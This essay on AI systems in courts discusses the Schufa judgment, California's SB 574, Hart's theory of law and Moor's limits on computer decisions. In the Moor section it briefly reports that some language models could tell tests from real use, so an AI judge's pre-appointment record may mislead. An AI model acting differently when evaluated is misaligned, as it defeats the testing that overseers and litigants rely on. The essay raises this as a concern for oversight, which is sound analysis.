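The European Union's Court of Justice paid much more attention to who had actually decided in a case about credit. A German woman had failed to get a loan after the credit agency Schufa supplied a negative report on her. When she asked how it had calculated her score, Schufa explained the method only in broad terms and kept the weightings secret. It added that its customers, not Schufa, decided about contracts.

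Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the Schufa judgment, the CJEU held that producing a credit score was itself such a decision, because the score played "a determining role" in whether the bank would lend. As a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the court relied on the German court's description of how banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

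The court worried that treating the score as only a preparatory step would open a way round Article 22. Schufa could say that the bank had decided, and the bank could not explain a score whose calculation it had never seen. Similarly, the judge in the deposit case would be officially responsible for the ruling but might not know why the machine rated the landlord's account as credible.

A litigant could use the Schufa judgment to argue that a machine's draft is the real decision if the judge nearly always follows it. But the judgment concerned a private agency's credit scores, and a court might not extend it to drafts that a judge is legally bound to review. A high approval rate should not be enough either, because the careful judge in the example also follows the draft 99 per cent of the time. The litigant would need evidence like the planted errors to show that the draft determined the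 result. Even then, a legislature could permit the practice openly, because Article 22 allows automated decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

### California's dispute over disclosure

In California, legislators and judges spent much of 2026 arguing about whether litigants should at least know when AI has worked on a ruling. The Los Angeles court's AI tool, Learned Hand, combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to act as a kind of law clerk. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026) reported in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* that people in court would not know whether the tool was reviewing their case.

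A June version of a state bill, SB 574, would have required judges to disclose whether they or their staff had relied on generative AI to research or draft a ruling. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), legislators agreed to drop that requirement and instead have the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, revisit its standard. Under that standard, judges need only consider disclosure when they use AI to create content for the public.

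The governor signed the bill on 30 September. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), is stricter on lawyers and arbitrators than on judges. Lawyers must tell the court when they have used generative AI in any document they submit, and arbitrators may not delegate any part of their decision-making to it. The tenant in a California case, however, may never learn whether the judge used AI.

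The courts had resisted outside control before. In a 2025 *Senate Floor Alert*, the Judicial Council of California opposed a bill on automated decisions unless it excluded the judiciary, though the council agreed that people should not hand their decisions over to machines. Schwartz, writing before SB 574 became law, wanted the courts to be more open because secrecy makes people more suspicious. She called for debate about "adjudicative AI", including tools that propose rulings, while the pilots are still running. She also wanted courts to measure such things as accuracy, workload and the results of appeals. Courts should also measure how many of the machine's mistakes their judges catch, since none of those measures would show this directly.

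### Remedies and their limits

Disclosing the use of AI takes little effort and lets the losing side examine a ruling more closely. But a notice that "the court used AI" could mean that software corrected the spelling or that it chose the winner. If judges used AI in nearly every case, litigants would learn very little from the notice. Judges may also prefer not to disclose it. After a Texas federal judge told the *Wall Street Journal* how he had used AI in an election case, an appeals court commented that the public must not get the impression that judges outsource their decisions, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

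Another possibility is to punish judges who use AI recklessly. In 2026, New York senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill to prohibit judges from citing fabricated legal authority (Post Journal, *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions*, 2026). Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) describes its aim as disciplining such judges. The threat should make judges check their citations, but a hurried judge could do that, or have software do it, and still sign everything else unread.

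Requiring the judge to decide first deals with anchoring more directly. The judge would record a provisional result and a sentence of reasons before opening the draft. Dominguez Braswell suggests that an AI system could store this first instinct and show it to the judge later, to help the judge check whether the final view is well tested or just the original bias. She warns that a badly designed system could instead reinforce the first instinct. She also wants the record protected like a judge's private notes, since others could use it to profile how judges decide.

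Having the judge form her own view before she sees the machine's draft helps less if she bases that view on a summary written by the same machine. If the summary doesn't mention that an entry is missing from the cleaner's books, she will probably believe the landlord before she has seen any draft. To form an independent view, she has to read at least the main evidence herself, which takes up much of the time the machine was supposed to save. A court with Schwartz's caseload could probably do this only for serious cases and a random sample of the rest.

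Courts could also pick some cases at random for judges to decide without AI. This would keep judges in practice and provide a comparison with the cases decided using AI. Suppose a court with 2,000 deposit claims a year sets aside 100. If tenants win 60 per cent of the claims decided with AI and 50 per cent of those decided without it, the gap is barely large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. A gap of three points could easily be due to chance, so a small court would have to collect results for years to detect a difference that small.

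The people in those 100 cases would wait longer, and if the machine is more accurate than the judge, some would lose claims they should have won. The judge could get much of the same practice from closed files without affecting anyone's deposit. But closed files could not show how AI is changing the results of current cases. To find that out, a court would have to keep human judges deciding some of them. If it permanently set aside 5 per cent of its cases for this, humans would always actually decide at least that share.

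## Who would settle disputes about an AI court

Even if a country let machines decide every ordinary dispute, people would still have disputes about the machines. Suppose a tenant loses her claim, and her lawyer then discovers that parliament created the AI court with fewer votes than the constitution requires. Somebody would have to decide whether the court was legally established.

The tenant might have other complaints of this kind. The court might have ordered her to pay the landlord $2,600 when the statute limits it to $2,000. It might have misread the date on her lease because of a fault. Or the ministry might have installed a new version in April, after she filed her claim in March, and the old version would have ruled for her. Updates like this matter because much of the discretion judges once had now lies in the machine's design.

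If the AI court rules on these complaints, it is judging a case about itself. If a second machine rules on them, the tenant can question whether that machine was validly set up, and the same problem arises for any machine that rules on that question. So it seems a human must have the final say, even if decades pass without anyone needing it.

### Human courts have the same problem

Human tribunals already decide questions about their own authority, which is tolerable when somebody else can correct their decisions. Ciarb's *Jurisdictional Challenges* (2015), a guideline from a professional body for arbitrators, says arbitrators' power to decide whether they have jurisdiction is a universally accepted principle of international arbitration. English law normally also lets them decide whether their own tribunal is properly constituted, though a party can challenge their decision.

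A human court that corrected AI courts could be very small if it only annulled faulty decisions and left the claims to a new decision-maker. Justice Martin Sheehan of the Cour supérieure du Québec did this in the case about the invented citations, *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). He annulled the award but did not decide the claim himself, and Wolters Kluwer reports that he gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

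A supreme court, however, also has nobody above it. If a litigant claims that its judges were never validly appointed, those judges may be the only ones who can decide the claim. If the endless chain of questions ruled out a machine as the last judge, it would also rule out a human. In practice, disputes end because people accept the highest court's answer. An AI court would likewise depend on whether people could accept its answers, and on whose acceptance counts.

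### What makes something count as law

Hart's explanation of why the chain stops is the best known. He distinguished primary rules, which govern what people do, from secondary rules, which govern how a society identifies, changes and applies the primary ones. The most important secondary rule is the rule of recognition. It identifies some feature that people treat as what Hart called "a conclusive affirmative indication" that a rule belongs to their law (quoted in *In Defense of Hart*). His British example was the rule that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law.

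An AI court's order against a tenant is valid if the statute that set up the court is valid, and that statute is valid if parliament passed it as the constitution requires. The constitution counts as law because officials treat it as law. The rule they use to tell which statutes are valid can't get its own validity from a statute. It exists because they follow it and criticise anyone who doesn't. The order's validity therefore depends on a practice that officials share, and not on a particular judge.

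Hart also described rules of adjudication, which determine who may settle disputes. In *Artificial intelligence and the model of rules*, Canalli (2023) finds nothing in these rules that would prevent a legal system from appointing a machine as judge, provided it can reason as judges do. But someone other than the machine would still have to accept the rule authorizing its appointment.

In *HLA Hart's Concept of Law and the Problem with Computerized Officials*, Knowlton argues that a legal system could not consist entirely of computerised officials. Officials must accept the secondary rules, and for Hart this means using them as a standard for criticising others and themselves. Knowlton thinks machines cannot criticise themselves because they cannot reflect on what they have done. If programmers counted as officials, they could accept the rules instead, but then the system would have human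 officials.

The point about self-criticism is weaker now that a language model can review its own draft, find that it applied the wrong deadline and explain the mistake. Knowlton could reply that this only looks like reflection. That reply raises the same disagreement people have about whether machines understand their reasons.

Baude and Sachs (2023), in *The Official Story of the Law*, ask much less of officials. They imagine that every American judge secretly takes orders from a conspiracy while citing the Constitution in public. In their view the Constitution would still be the law, because the judges publicly treat it as the common standard. A poker player with an ace up his sleeve likewise relies on the rule that aces are valuable. If acceptance depends on public conduct rather than sincere commitment, a machine that cites the statutes and condemns departures from them might count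 as accepting them. *The Anarchist Official* raises a related problem for Hart, whose theory may need amending if a legal system can keep working when its key officials deny that law gives them reasons to act.

Baude and Sachs also deny that law depends only on officials accepting its rules. In baseball, three outs end an inning because players and fans, as well as umpires, accept that rule. If they are right, a country could have machines in every official post and still have law, as long as its people used the rules to make claims and to criticise one another.

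The difficult case is a country whose people obey the rules without accepting them. Hart thought a society could have a legal system even if only its officials accepted the rules, though he called such a society "deplorably sheeplike". If all the officials were machines, no human would accept the rules. The country would then still have a legal system only if a machine's acceptance counts.

Shared acceptance may also fail when people most need it. Hart thought it "crucial" that officials share one view of the rule of recognition, a claim that Howarth and Stark tested in *HLA Hart's secondary rules*. According to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), they found that British officials' views varied considerably, especially on unusual constitutional cases. Some felt bound by parts of international law whatever Parliament said. A dispute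 over whether an AI court exists would be a very unusual constitutional case. If officials disagreed, the police and the civil service, rather than judges, might settle it by choosing whose orders to follow.

### Why a prediction is not a ruling

Researchers in AI and law have also pointed out that a court, unlike a program that forecasts its rulings, has the power to settle a legal question. Suppose a program gives a 70 per cent chance that the highest court will treat a text message as "written", but the court holds that it isn't. The forecast favoured the wrong answer, and the court's answer is right for this case because the court has ruled, even though there may have been no independent fact for either to get right. Whether the ruling lasts depends on whether later courts and lawyers endorse it.

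A program, however accurate it becomes, is not a court until a legislature gives it a court's power. Its answer about text messages would then settle the matter as a human court's would.

The exception is a ruling on the court's own power. If an AI court rules that parliament validly created it, that ruling has legal force only if parliament did. A human court ruling on its own power has the same problem, and it too depends on people accepting its answer.

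That acceptance has limits, even when a ruling is final. Hart compared a court to the scorer in a game. Players can tolerate a few bad calls, but if the scorer keeps ignoring the scoring rule, they will eventually reject his calls or find that, in Hart's words, "the game has changed". Tenants and landlords would face the same choice if the AI court began to ignore the 30-day limit. They could demand that someone repair the court or start treating its rulings as the new law.

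### Final authority without human judges

Even if humans must make the final decision, they don't have to be judges. A legislature or the voters could deal with each of the tenant's complaints.

| Complaint | How people could deal with it without human judges |
|---|---|
| Parliament never validly created the court | Voters confirm or abolish the court in a referendum |
| The court exceeded its $2,000 limit | Parliament cancels all orders above the limit |
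| A fault made the court misread dates | Auditors test it against a published standard, and it rehears the affected cases |
| The wrong version decided the case | A statute says in advance that the version in use on the filing date governs |

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a similar division of work for handling malfunctions in AI used by government agencies. Courts and the legislature would define what an audit must cover and leave to others only the technical evaluation they cannot do themselves. Anyone challenging a decision would have to address the agency's records of how the system behaves, rather than simply call AI untrustworthy. A legislature could set the audit standard for an AI court without any judge's help.

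A parliamentary committee could also hear the tenant's complaint itself, but the system would then no longer do without human adjudication, even if nobody on the committee was called a judge. To avoid this, politicians would have to act through general measures, like those in the table.

Politicians are also badly placed to judge complaints about themselves. In the tenant's first complaint, parliament would be deciding whether it had broken the constitution. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that judicial review is especially necessary as governments rely more on private contractors, prediction and automated decisions. This is a good reason to keep a few independent human judges for disputes about the AI court. It does not rule out a system without them, and a referendum would at least take the decision away from the politicians who caused the dispute.

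Human judges might not answer the question either. In Albania, opposition lawmakers challenged presidential decrees connected with the appointment of Diella, an AI system the government calls a "virtual minister", and the Constitutional Court rejected the challenge on 8 October 2026. According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026), the court said that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. But it also held that it could not review provisions of this kind, and that the 39 lawmakers lacked standing to bring a dispute between state powers. A later report, Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026), adds that the decrees created no new ministry. The ruling left the decrees in force, so anyone who still objects to Diella will have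 to persuade parliament or the voters.

### Moor on what computers should never decide

Long before an AI court was practical, the philosopher James Moor asked which decisions people should keep for themselves. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) distinguished the ability to decide from the power to decide. Many people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to. People can also give that kind of power to a computer, and Moor warned that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control".

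Moor disagreed with Weizenbaum, who thought computers should never judge people, whatever their abilities. Moor considered it an empirical question how well a computer decides. Where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in betting on horses, one can check its record. Where standards are fuzzy, as in court, one also has to examine its justifications. He thought "the computer says so" should carry no weight until someone had rigorously tested the computer. Such testing has become harder to rely on, because by 2026 some language models could often tell a test from real use. An AI judge's good results before its appointment may therefore be a poor guide to how it would rule afterwards.

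Moor then considered three plausible limits and rejected them all. They would bar computers from making decisions that humans want to make, that humans make better, or that humans cannot override. The last would guarantee people a final say. Moor's counterexample was a country where computers drive more safely than people, and accidents soar whenever a passenger takes over. He thought there would be a persuasive case for removing the override.

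The same could be true of a court. If human judges reversed 100 of the machine's rulings a year, and 80 of those had been right, the reversals would leave 60 more wrong rulings than before. But this argument works only where people agree on what counts as a mistake, as they do about car crashes. It is much weaker when people object that the machine has the wrong aim.

Moor accepted one limit, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are or which of them come first. People judge every other decision by those values, and they have no further standard for checking a machine that changed the values themselves. He thought this would leave computers plenty to decide, because people rarely change their basic values.

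Moor's limit is harder to apply to courts than he suggests. A judge who decides whether a newspaper may name a suspect before trial has to rank press freedom against a fair trial. If that counts as setting priorities among basic values, the limit excludes AI judges from many constitutional cases, though from far fewer if the legislature has already ranked the two. Either way, the people who set the priorities could be legislators.

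Moor also argued that people have a continuing duty to ask how competent the computer is, how that has been shown, and why it is better than a person for the job. He feared that economic pressure would discourage them from asking. A ministry that saves money by replacing judges, for example, may not want these questions answered.

### Powers people hold and powers they can use

Giving humans the final say over an AI court achieves little if they can't use that power in practice. The British monarch can still legally refuse to approve a bill that Parliament has passed, but no monarch has done so since 1708, and a refusal today would cause a crisis. Parliament's power to dismiss an AI court could likewise remain in law but become too disruptive to use.

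To use that power, people would first have to notice that something was wrong, which is harder once few of them have practice in judging. They would also need a replacement for the machine. For example, an AI court might decide a million cases a year in a country that keeps 200 human judges in reserve, each able to decide 1,000 a year. If parliament suspended the machine for six months, 500,000 new cases would arrive and the judges would decide 100,000 of them. A government facing a backlog of 400,000 cases might prefer to leave a faulty court running.

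Arbitration offers a better model, because courts regularly use their power over it. In Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Debate*, three specialists considered an agreement in which two parties let an AI system decide their dispute and promise not to object. All three thought the agreement could not eliminate the risk that a court would refuse to enforce the award. One of them, the arbitrator Sophie Nappert, said it could never override the New York Convention's public-policy ground for refusing enforcement. Losing parties have a strong reason to raise that ground, so courts will probably keep using their power.

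*Judge AI* suggests that in public courts, AI could resolve low-stakes disputes that depend on applying rules mechanically, while human judges review its work much as they now review government agencies. The judges would stay in practice, and litigants would know where to complain. But the arrangement works only if people bring complaints, and someone who has lost $200 may not bother.

Keeping an older version of the machine in reserve would cost less than keeping 200 judges. If an update went wrong, parliament could switch to the older version overnight, with no queue of cases. This would not help if both versions shared a defect, or if the complaint was that parliament never had enough votes to create the court.
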